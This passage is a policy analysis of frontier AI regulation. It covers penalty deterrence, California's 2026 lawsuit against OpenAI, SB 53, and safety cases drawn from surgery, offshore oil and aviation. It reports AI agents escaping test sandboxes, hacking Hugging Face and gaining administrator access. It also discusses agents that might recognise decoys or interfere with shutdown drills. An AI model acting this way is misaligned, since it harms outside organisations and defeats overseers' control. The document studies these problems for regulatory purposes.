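A company that cares only about money will comply if the expected penalty is larger than what it gains from the breach:

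p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the state detects the breach and wins, F is the penalty, and G is the gain. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. At that rate, a $1 million penalty equals about 11 minutes of revenue, New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation equals about 34 minutes, and a fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days.

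Suppose a company of this size has a new model that will raise its revenue by 1%, and it can release the model two weeks earlier by skipping a test its framework requires. The earlier release would bring in about $18 million in extra revenue. A $1 million penalty wouldn't deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. If the state catches one offender in ten, the penalty has to exceed $180 million to deter it. At the same revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.41 billion, which would outweigh the gain if the company thought the chance of paying it was more than about 1.3%.

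These figures somewhat overstate the temptation, since revenue isn't profit and some customers would have bought the model two weeks later. They also overstate the European fine, because the Commission calculates it from turnover in the previous year, when fast-growing companies earned much less. If last year's turnover was a quarter of the current rate, the maximum fine would equal less than three days of current revenue. The Commission also has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so few companies should expect the maximum.

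A low cap on penalties limits how much better detection can help. If audits and whistleblowers raised the chance of being caught from 10% to 50%, the expected penalty under a $1 million cap would rise only from $100,000 to $500,000. The original $10 million cap wouldn't have been enough in this example either. A penalty based on turnover is more robust because it grows with the company and with the value of releasing early.

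A court can also make a company hand over its profits from the breach, which lawyers call disgorgement. This isn't enough alone, because a company that keeps its gain nine times out of ten and loses it once still profits from breaking the rule. The penalty on top of disgorgement has to exceed G × (1 − p)/p, which is $162 million in the example. The profit from a skipped test is also hard to calculate, since nobody knows what would have happened if the company had run it.

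**Orders** can cost a company much more than fines. If a court stopped a company with $47 billion in annual revenue from selling a model that brought in a fifth of that, the company would lose about $180 million a week. The June export controls on two Anthropic models had that kind of effect without any fine. SB 53 provides only for civil penalties against developers, so a state that wants a court to order a company to change how it trains or tests its models has to use another law.

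The risk to a company's reputation can also deter misconduct. A company found to have lied about safety could lose customers and staff, and legislators would have a reason to pass stricter rules. This deterrent is stronger for lies and broken promises, which the public can understand, than for technical failures that take an expert to explain. It also depends on discovery, so it does little to deter process failures that are likely to go unnoticed.

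A state could easily be reluctant to punish companies whose funding helps its budget, though California did sue OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, the funding helped turn the state's deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus.

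### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings the state's two claims under the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance, not SB 53. Both are much older than SB 53 and were written for businesses of every kind. A breach of SB 53 could perhaps count as an "unlawful" business practice, which the Unfair Competition Law covers, but AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), which quotes from the 31-page filing, describes no such argument. SB 53 doesn't bar the older claims, since it states that its duties are in addition to those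 under other laws.

The older laws have practical advantages for the state. SB 53's ban on false statements concerns catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so it may not cover a promise about the security of a test environment. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold, and it also allows a court to order changes in how a company operates.

**The unfair-competition claim** mainly concerns whether OpenAI's public statements were true. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. The complaint also says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The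 claim also covers the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

To prove that OpenAI broke its policies, the state will need to show what they required and what the staff did. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises one example, the state's allegations about the September training run in which an agent queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted in August for serious alerts applied, the two-hour delay would be a clear breach. If it didn't, the state would have to argue that the rule should have been broader, which is much harder to win.

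**The nuisance claim** directly challenges the adequacy of OpenAI's testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes a public nuisance as something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A court could accept this even if OpenAI had followed every internal policy, so nuisance law could supply the standard of adequacy that SB 53 lacks. The state would still need to persuade the court that the testing was unreasonable, and the court would have no technical standard to guide its judgement.

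OpenAI could reply that the damage was limited. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets and hadn't affected other customer-facing models or packages. The state's argument therefore depends heavily on what could happen next time. The complaint cites later incidents to support this argument, including attacks on OpenAI's own systems in which agents gained administrator access.

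OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by the time of the lawsuit, but the complaint says the company told investigators of more than 80. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The larger figure counts the losses of control over agents during testing that OpenAI disclosed to the state. They weren't necessarily successful attacks, and some may have been minor. The gap between the figures could reflect concealment, different definitions, or incidents that OpenAI was still reviewing. Outsiders can't tell which without an agreed definition of a loss of control.

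The two sides also disagree about access to evidence. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI around the beginning of October (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to.

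If the state's account is accurate, the attorney general still didn't have a full list of the incidents four months after the attack, which shows how slowly an authority can learn facts that the company holds. A lawsuit may help, because a court can order OpenAI to produce documents, but that takes time, and OpenAI could release several new models before trial.

The state is seeking a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and end the alleged nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property obtained through unfair competition and give up any profits from it. In addition, it seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total would depend mainly on how the court counted violations. If it counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less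 than a single maximum penalty under SB 53. If it instead counted every customer who received a misleading statement, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion.

The court order may matter more than either. A judge could require better isolation for dangerous tests, or an outside monitor with access to OpenAI's records. That would give OpenAI a specific, enforceable safety process, but the judge would have to write it with help from experts hired by the two sides, and it would apply only to OpenAI.

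OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

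The objection to being singled out is reasonable as a point about policy, since a rule for the whole industry would be fairer than a lawsuit against one company. It's a weaker defence in court. If every lab struggles to contain its agents, that suggests OpenAI wasn't unusually careless, but it also suggests that OpenAI knew about the danger. The legal complaint uses the second point to support its claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

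### Promises with no penalty attached

By contrast, the voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September sets no penalty for a company that hires a weak auditor, misses a deadline or withdraws. It also gives no authority the power to demand evidence.

The accord asks for an external audit, which California's SB 53 does not require, but only SB 53 carries penalties. A company could therefore comply fully with both and never face an auditor whose findings a government could act on.

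Public promises can still acquire some legal force. If a company announced that an external auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, California might treat this as a misleading statement under the Unfair Competition Law. The claim might also violate SB 53's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk. Since the legal risk comes from the false claim, the company could avoid it by saying less. Neither law would obviously stop the company from openly leaving the accord.

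SB 53 provides a more deliberate way to make voluntary guidance binding. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules. After that, failing to meet the federal standard violates SB 53, even if there is no federal penalty.

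### Evidence first, or verification first

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it lets companies write their own rules and gives the state few ways to check compliance. Critics blame lobbying for some of this. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after pressure from the technology industry. Amendments also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and moved risk assessments of internal models from public reports to confidential summaries. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

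The law's defenders can answer that it was meant to gather evidence before the state decided on stricter rules. In his veto message, Newsom objected to regulation without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He then convened the researchers who wrote the state's report on frontier AI policy. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a "light-touch" bill that puts the group's recommendations into practice and relies on transparency. From January 2027, the state must publish anonymised annual summaries of incident reports and of reports from employees. The Department of Technology must also advise each year on whether to change the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers.

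This is a good defence of having no standard for adequate testing. In 2025, nobody could have said with much confidence how many hours of testing were enough, and a number fixed then might already be useless. It is a less convincing defence of having no audits, because checking whether ten testers each worked 50 hours doesn't depend on any unsettled science. The results would also be useful evidence about which companies keep their promises.

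The incident rules are also a problem for the defence. A state that wants to learn about a new danger should collect near misses, because they are more common than disasters and nobody has to be hurt first. SB 53 requires reports mainly after serious harm. OpenAI's agents attacked another company for two and a half days, and California says this didn't have to be reported. If the other losses of control were less serious, most of them probably didn't have to be reported either, so the state's first annual summary could omit the most informative incidents of 2026.

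The state could fix this without deciding what counts as an adequate process. It could require companies to report confidentially whenever a model gets out of its test environment or reaches an outside system without permission, even if no one is harmed. Confidentiality would give companies less reason to fear publicity, and SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Opposition may also be weaker than it was in 2025. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which opposed the law before it passed, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

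## What process rules and checklists achieved in other industries

Laws on frontier AI are too new to show whether requiring a safety process reduces harm. Other industries have had such requirements for decades, and researchers have compared results with and without them in chemical plants and operating theatres. The evidence from oil platforms and military aircraft comes mainly from accident inquiries, which can show how a process failed but not how often it prevents an accident.

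### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and to write down goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The laws didn't limit pollution or prescribe how to cut it. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested whether they reduced pollution anyway, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the United States.

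A plant that polluted less after its state passed such a law might have improved without one, so Bennear compared the changes at plants under a planning law with the changes at other plants. Suppose releases at a covered plant fall from 100,000 pounds a year to 70,000, while releases at a similar plant in a state without such a law fall from 100,000 to 80,000. The law probably caused only 10,000 pounds of the covered plant's 30,000-pound reduction, because the other plant cut 20,000 without it.

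The covered plants reduced their total releases by more than the others. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means using or creating less of a chemical. Bennear concludes that the laws measurably improved plants' environmental performance. Because the study includes thousands of plants and a comparison group, it is much stronger evidence for a process rule than a story about one well-run company.

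The comparison has weaknesses. States chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may have put more pressure on polluters in other ways. Pounds are also a crude measure of harm, since a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another.

Plants reported these figures themselves to a federal database called the Toxics Release Inventory. In the 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency inspected about 3% of the reporting firms a year, and most figures were estimates. A planning law could itself change these estimates. A plant that studies its chemicals closely may discover leaks it had never reported, which would hide a real improvement, or it may find a way to calculate lower figures. Another study of these programmes, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending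 on how well regulators can verify them.

One likely reason that plans reduced pollution in Massachusetts, even though firms could legally ignore them, is that toxic chemicals cost money to buy and dispose of. A firm that has to look for ways to use less may find some that save money, and it will adopt those without being ordered to. The benefit could shrink over time as firms run out of easy savings.

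Some AI risks probably work the same way. A developer that has to list every system its internal agents can reach may find access that nobody needs and that is easy to remove. But planning alone is unlikely to help much where the fix would delay a release.

It would also be hard to repeat Bennear's study for AI. Thousands of chemical plants report every year in the same unit. There are so few frontier developers that one company's bad year could outweigh the effect of any law, and no comparable yearly figure exists for the risk of a catastrophe.

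### One surgical checklist, two very different results

Surgery has better outcome data because hospitals record which patients die. In 2008, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery, and researchers turned them into a 19-item checklist. The surgical team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, team members introduce themselves by name and confirm that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.

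Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. Deaths fell by almost half. The checklist then spread quickly around the world, and Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, found almost no change in deaths after hospitals there adopted checklists.

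| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 pilot sites | 101, nearly all that perform surgery in the province |
| Size | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 109,341 procedures before, 106,370 after |
| Start of the "after" period | First week of use | Three months after introduction |
| Source of data on complications | Trained collectors and clinical teams | Administrative records |
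| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals ticked the boxes without carrying out the steps. In the eight-hospital study, a local investigator led the project with management's support. The researchers told each hospital where its care was deficient, adapted the checklist to its routine and visited in person. Ontario required no formal team training. Its hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, considered such self-reported figures unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

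Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital whose results probably support this explanation less than they seem to. After the checklist became compulsory there, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% for patients with a complete checklist and didn't fall for the rest. Much of that gap probably reflects which patients got a complete checklist. A team rushing to save someone with a burst artery may skip items, and that patient is more likely to die anyway.

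Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 used a special programme or training to introduce the checklist, so lack of preparation can't be the whole explanation either. Early adopters, who were presumably keener, did no better than late ones. Even in the eight-hospital study, staff carried out all six tracked safety steps for only 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2% before the checklist.

The other main explanation is that the first study overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so its estimate of the checklist's effect includes anything else that improved at the same time. Staff also knew they were in a study, and people often work more carefully when they know this (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the result, but that doesn't rule out the effect, because the teams without an observer also knew about the study.

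The figures for individual hospitals are consistent with both explanations. In one poorer hospital, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, while the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 29.8% to 96.2%. A checklist could plausibly prevent infections this way. But at one hospital in a rich country, staff were already doing all six steps for 94.1% of patients, and that figure barely changed. Complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork, extra attention during the study, or chance could explain this.

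Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because most went home the same day and few died even before the checklist was introduced. But the study found no clear reduction in deaths among emergency patients either, and their risk of death was over 4%.

The Ontario study found no significant change in deaths, but a modest benefit from the checklist remains quite possible. The best estimate is about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 later procedures, and the data are compatible with anything from about 150 fewer to about 20 more. The study does rule out an effect in Ontario as large as the first study's, since the same proportional fall would have meant about 350 fewer deaths.

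The Ontario results also show why success stories are weak evidence. Of the 101 hospitals, six had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more. At the usual statistical threshold, about five would show a significant change by chance alone. If only the six that improved had published their results, the checklist would have looked very effective.

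Neither study assigned the checklist at random, so I can't confidently pick one explanation. Together, though, they give little reason to expect a mandate to match the results of a pilot.

A regulator that makes AI developers report whether they ran each required test should expect the same problem with self-reported compliance. The novelty may also wear off, so a process that works well for the first release under a new law could become a formality by the fifth.

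A checklist is easier to write and to judge for surgery than for AI. The human body doesn't change from one year to the next, so an item about antibiotics stays useful, and patients don't recognise the checklist and change their behaviour. Ontario could also count deaths and find out within months that its policy had done less than it hoped. A government that mandates an AI checklist may have no deaths to count, and so no way to notice if the checklist is disappointing.

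### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and 167 people died. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The next shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing, and gas escaped. The platform had a written permit system meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

A public inquiry led by Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, concluded that government inspections had been superficial and that operators should have to show how they controlled their own major hazards. Regulations passed in 1992 barred each installation from operating until the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case. By then, that agency had taken over offshore safety from the energy department, which also promoted oil production.

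Britain has had no platform disaster on that scale since, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work. Under the 3/n rule, 34 years without one show only that such disasters probably happen less than once every 11 years on average. If they happened once every 30 years on average without safety cases, the chance of seeing none in 34 years would still be about one in three. The regulator and the technology also changed over that period, so even a clear improvement would be hard to credit to safety cases alone.

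AI law could copy the requirement that an outside authority accept a safety case before operations begin. Inspection would be harder to copy, because the inspectors deal with installations that stay in place for decades and whose main dangers, such as fire and explosion, engineers understand well. Inspectors may not have time to learn how a frontier model fails before it becomes obsolete.

### The Nimrod's missed fire hazard

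A safety case can also miss the hazard that matters most. On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the most probable cause was that fuel escaped during air-to-air refuelling, collected in a bay beside one of the tanks and ignited on a hot-air duct. Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in a speech that the crew couldn't reach the fire and that this part of the aircraft had no automatic fire suppression.

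The Nimrod had a safety case, finished about 18 months before the aircraft was lost. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

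The main reason he gives is that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork for a conclusion they already held. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, partly because the aircraft had changed. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists design flaws dating from 1969, 1979 and 1989, and flights made before a flaw was introduced don't show that the aircraft was safe with it.

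The fire needed both leaking fuel and a hot surface, and information was available about each. But a chapter of the review, reproduced by the veterans' group UKMAMS OBA, criticises the lack of any monitoring of fuel-leak trends or analysis of past duct failures. It also describes management coping with shrinking resources and growing demands, despite earlier warnings about this conflict.

The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to the statement *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The inquiry shows that an expensive document and an independent adviser aren't enough if everyone involved expects the same answer. Because it examined a safety case that had failed, it can't show how many others caught a hazard in time.

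AI developers could easily make the "safe anyway" mistake. Each time a company releases a model without a disaster, its staff have more reason to assume that the next one will be fine, even though a new model can differ from its predecessor far more than a modified aircraft does. Developers also have records of near misses that they could analyse for trends, as the Nimrod's managers should have done with leaks. But engineers already knew that fuel ignites on hot metal, whereas developers writing an AI safety case may have to find dangers that nobody understands yet, so diligence alone may not be enough.

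### A safety case with a list of topics

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists topics that the case must address, such as how the vehicle deals with pedestrians, how its makers tested it and what happens when maintenance is poor. The list makes the developer less likely to overlook something important. The standard doesn't set a pass mark for driving or prescribe particular tests. A developer that thinks a topic doesn't apply to its vehicle must explain why, and an independent assessor can challenge the explanation.

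This combines a checklist with a process rule, because everyone has to answer the same questions but can give different answers. Answering them can still become a formality if assessors accept any paragraph under each heading. The existence of a standard also isn't evidence that it prevents crashes.

UL 4600's format would suit frontier AI fairly well. A list could require every developer to discuss evaluation awareness, for example, without specifying how to measure it. The contents are harder to transfer. Road hazards are familiar after a century of driving, and companies can count crashes per mile, so UL 4600 could be based on much more experience than any such list for AI.

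### The FDA's attempt to certify developers

Makers of medical software, like makers of AI, can update their products faster than a regulator can review them. In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began testing whether it could assess a company thoroughly and then review that company's products more lightly. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports the results. Only nine companies took part, because federal agencies need special approval to collect identical information from ten or more.

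The FDA appraised companies on 12 subjects, including leadership, risk management and testing. It also identified 250 possible performance measures in categories such as complaints, defects and security. It then tried the approach on applications it had already reviewed. It also planned to compare mock applications containing the appraisal results with ordinary reviews of new products. The tests didn't affect any real approval decisions.

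The agency learned more from data on how well a company's processes worked than from the written procedures alone. But it had begun without fixed criteria, to avoid constraining the design too early, and the early appraisals were too vague to support regulatory decisions. Reviewers also needed either a plain statement that the company was certified or a detailed report, because short summaries left them with more questions than answers.

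The FDA found that one appraisal of a company could cover general matters, such as how the company develops software, for several products. The appraisal couldn't replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products, and the agency considered these checks particularly valuable for novel or high-risk products. More work was needed even to identify low-risk products for which an appraisal would be enough.

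In September 2022, the FDA ended its Pre-Cert pilot and concluded that the approach wasn't practical under existing law. The agency couldn't require companies to provide the extra information, and few products were available to test. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* notes that at least one expert had warned the agency early on that it lacked the legal authority. The pilot therefore never fully tested the idea, so it doesn't prove that appraising developers doesn't work. The agency still thought a version with new legal powers could reduce the need for individual reviews.

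The finding about novel and high-risk products is the most relevant to frontier AI, since a new frontier model can easily be both. An appraisal of the developer could save an auditor from asking the same questions about record-keeping before every release, but the auditor would still have to test each model.

The FDA also observed levels of maturity that an AI auditor could use. At the lowest level, a company can show that it followed its documented process. At the next, it can show that it monitors measurements that support safety. At the highest, it can show specific times it improved the product because of those measurements. The hypothetical company might show that it retrained its filters after successful attacks on them rose. Such evidence is harder to fake than a policy document, and an auditor can check it against the records.

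The FDA had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It had been reviewing medical devices under the same basic law since 1976, and a medical product normally has a stated purpose that reviewers can judge it against. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so even an experienced reviewer would have to decide which uses to examine.

### Conditions for a process rule to work

Coglianese and Lazer's theory describes when a process rule is likely to be better than the alternatives. Experience in other industries suggests what else such a rule needs, but the state planning laws are the only case here with good statistical evidence that the rule worked.

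The planning laws probably worked partly because firms often benefited from acting on their plans. The surgical checklist had a similar advantage, since Haynes and colleagues found it neither costly nor slow to introduce. On the Nimrod, finding the hazard could have meant expensive work on an aircraft that was in demand. When a fix would cost a company more than the company would gain from it, as with many severe AI risks, the law has to change the incentive through penalties or the power to stop a release.

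People also have to carry out the process while they can still change the result. Surgical teams go through the checklist before the incision, and factory managers can change a production method after studying it. The Nimrod's safety case came three decades after the aircraft entered service. AI safety cases have a similar problem if developers start them only after building the model.

The process also needs a critical reader. British offshore regulators can refuse to accept a safety case, and the FDA kept its power to reject a product throughout the Pre-Cert pilot. The Nimrod's independent adviser didn't prevent a bad safety case from being accepted. A reader needs enough expertise to notice a missing hazard and enough independence to insist on an answer. The reader also needs criteria set in advance, which the pilot's first appraisals lacked.

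Finally, somebody has to compare a company's reports with actual outcomes. Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect compliance, and only the records of deaths and complications showed how little had changed. Bennear could evaluate the planning laws because plants reported their releases as well as their plans. Frontier AI meets this condition least well. Regulators can count escapes from test environments, successful attacks on filters and other near misses, but they don't know how closely those numbers track the risk of a catastrophe.

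## How much should be fixed for every developer

A law can leave most of the safety process to developers and still fix a few requirements for all of them. The EU's Code of Practice requires every company that signs it to consider the same four risks. In November 2026, a California state agency recommended going much further, with the state setting minimum standards for all large developers and licensed outsiders checking whether each developer met them.

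### California's November 2026 report

Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the recommendations in September, after AI agents had attacked outside companies. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked the Government Operations Agency to consider four ideas: stationing verification organisations inside large developers, having those organisations verify the documents developers must file, requiring a "kill switch", and making developers report more losses of control. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, already included outside audits and a kill switch.

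Newsom presented the agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington as a template for federal rules, according to the L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The report contains only recommendations, which need legislation to take effect. The Legislature doesn't return until 7 December, so there was no bill as of late November. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start work on one in January, according to his statement among the supporters' reactions in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

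The central recommendation is that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards for safety and security. These would apply throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*. SB 53, by contrast, mostly holds each company to its own framework.

**Licensed verification organisations** would turn the standards into tests. For example, if the state required developers to contain their models during hacking evaluations, a verification organisation could put a decoy computer outside the sandbox and see whether an agent reached it. If agents learned to recognise decoys, the organisation could design a new test without changing the standard. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the organisations would assess developers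 continuously and give the state their unredacted findings. The state could revoke an organisation's licence if it lost its independence or expertise. Large developers would have to undergo these checks, whereas under SB 813 nobody has to hire a verification organisation.

The agency recommends that the state consider assigning the organisations to developers, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI notes that it leaves the Legislature to decide who selects them and who pays. He finds this encouraging, but it is a large gap because evaluators currently sign contracts with the companies they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind the state's registry of AI auditors, raises this conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The agency also proposes funding a public computing service through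 a surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors, so it seems to expect developers to keep paying.

Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the definition of such incidents would cover more losses of control. CalMatters reports that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. At the hypothetical company, this extension could protect the ten outside testers if they revealed that managers had cut their hours.

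Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. If a company refused to contain a dangerous model, officials could order it to do so, but only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect immediately and a court would review it afterwards, although the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order when the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

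Anthropic's draft federal bill would make the government go to a judge first. That is reasonable for a release planned for next month, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for only two and a half days, so a hearing could easily have come too late. If officials issue an immediate order and are wrong, the developer loses revenue while it argues its case. Neither process would help with an attack nobody has noticed, and OpenAI took about a week to learn of this one.

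The last major recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could cap the practice. A cap would be hard to write, judging by Anthropic's trouble defining its own threshold for automated research. The disclosure rule would also need to define automated AI development carefully, because AI already writes most new code at the leading companies and much of that code is unrelated to training the next model.

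AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing, wants verification organisations to monitor self-improvement first. It also supports treating a company as a large developer if it spends heavily on AI research, whatever its revenue. This would close a gap in SB 53: a laboratory could spend billions of dollars on a powerful model and avoid most of the law's duties because it had sold nothing yet.

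The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, not harms such as automated discrimination and damage to children's mental health. Some of the people who wrote the recommendations argue that licensed auditors would later make those harms easier to assess too.

### A test for fixed requirements

If California adopts baseline standards, it will have to decide what belongs in them. The following test is this reference's own analysis. A requirement is suitable for a fixed rule if:

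- it makes sense for every covered developer
- an outsider can observe whether the developer met it
- it stays valid as models change
- a developer can't easily satisfy it with an empty gesture

The table applies the test to four possible requirements.

| Requirement | Makes sense for all | Observable | Stays valid | Hard to satisfy emptily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents within 48 hours | Yes | Yes, if the law defines when the clock starts | Yes | Partly |
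| Keep evaluation records for five years | Yes | Yes, by sampling | Yes | Partly |
| Demonstrate a shutdown | Only for models the developer runs itself | Yes | Mostly, if the drill changes too | Partly |
| Reach a pass mark on a named benchmark | No | Yes, if the law fixes the scoring | No | No |

A **reporting deadline** works well as a fixed rule because it depends on dates and requires no agreement about AI safety. Its main weakness is the starting point. If the clock starts when managers conclude that an incident has occurred, they have a reason to postpone that conclusion. The clock could instead start when an employee or an automated monitor first flags the event, with an exception for alerts that staff quickly show to be false. A company could also meet the deadline with a vague report, so the law should list what the first report must contain and require a fuller one later. METR's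 investigators were still correcting basic misunderstandings on their third visit to OpenAI, so officials shouldn't treat a report written in 48 hours as a reliable account of causes.

A rule on **keeping records** would also still work as technology changes, because any evaluation produces records of some kind. An inspector can choose a released model and ask for the complete results of one test. The rule would have to cover discarded runs, scoring decisions and the exact version tested, so that a company couldn't keep only the flattering files. It could also cover the model itself, so that investigators can run it, which METR couldn't do after the Hugging Face attack. Dangerous models and working exploits stored for years would attract thieves, so the rule would need to strictly limit who can open them.

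The **shutdown demonstration** is less universal, because an open-weight developer could pass a drill that covers only a fraction of the copies in use. For models a developer runs itself, an inspector can order the drill without warning and time it. To pass, the company should have to stop agents that are in the middle of tasks, cancel their passwords and check for copies elsewhere, rather than just switch off one idle server. The drill would also have to become harder over time, because OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of its systems, and an agent with that access might interfere with a shutdown in ways a cooperative model in a drill would not.

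### Why a benchmark pass mark does worst

Suppose the law requires a model to refuse at least 99% of the 1,000 harmful requests in a named benchmark. Compliance is easy to observe, which explains much of the rule's appeal. Officials would need to set the scoring rules, but then two competent assessors should get similar results.

The rule doesn't suit every developer, though. A company that sells an unfiltered hacking model only to vetted security firms would fail, even if its access controls were excellent. Another company could pass by making its model refuse any request that mentions security holes, which would also block people trying to fix them.

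The pass mark also becomes less meaningful as the test questions spread. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 requests have leaked into the training data, and the model has learned to refuse all of them. If it wrongly answers 2% of the other 400, it fails only eight times in total. It scores 99.2% and passes, although it answers unfamiliar harmful requests at twice the permitted rate. Benchmarks become less reliable in this way even when nobody cheats, and a legal pass mark would give companies another reason to train on similar questions.

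Secret questions would help, and under California's plan the verification organisations could keep replacing them. But a fixed requirement to refuse 99% of them would become stricter if the new questions were harder. Someone would have to reconsider the number each time the questions changed, which would defeat much of the purpose of fixing it.

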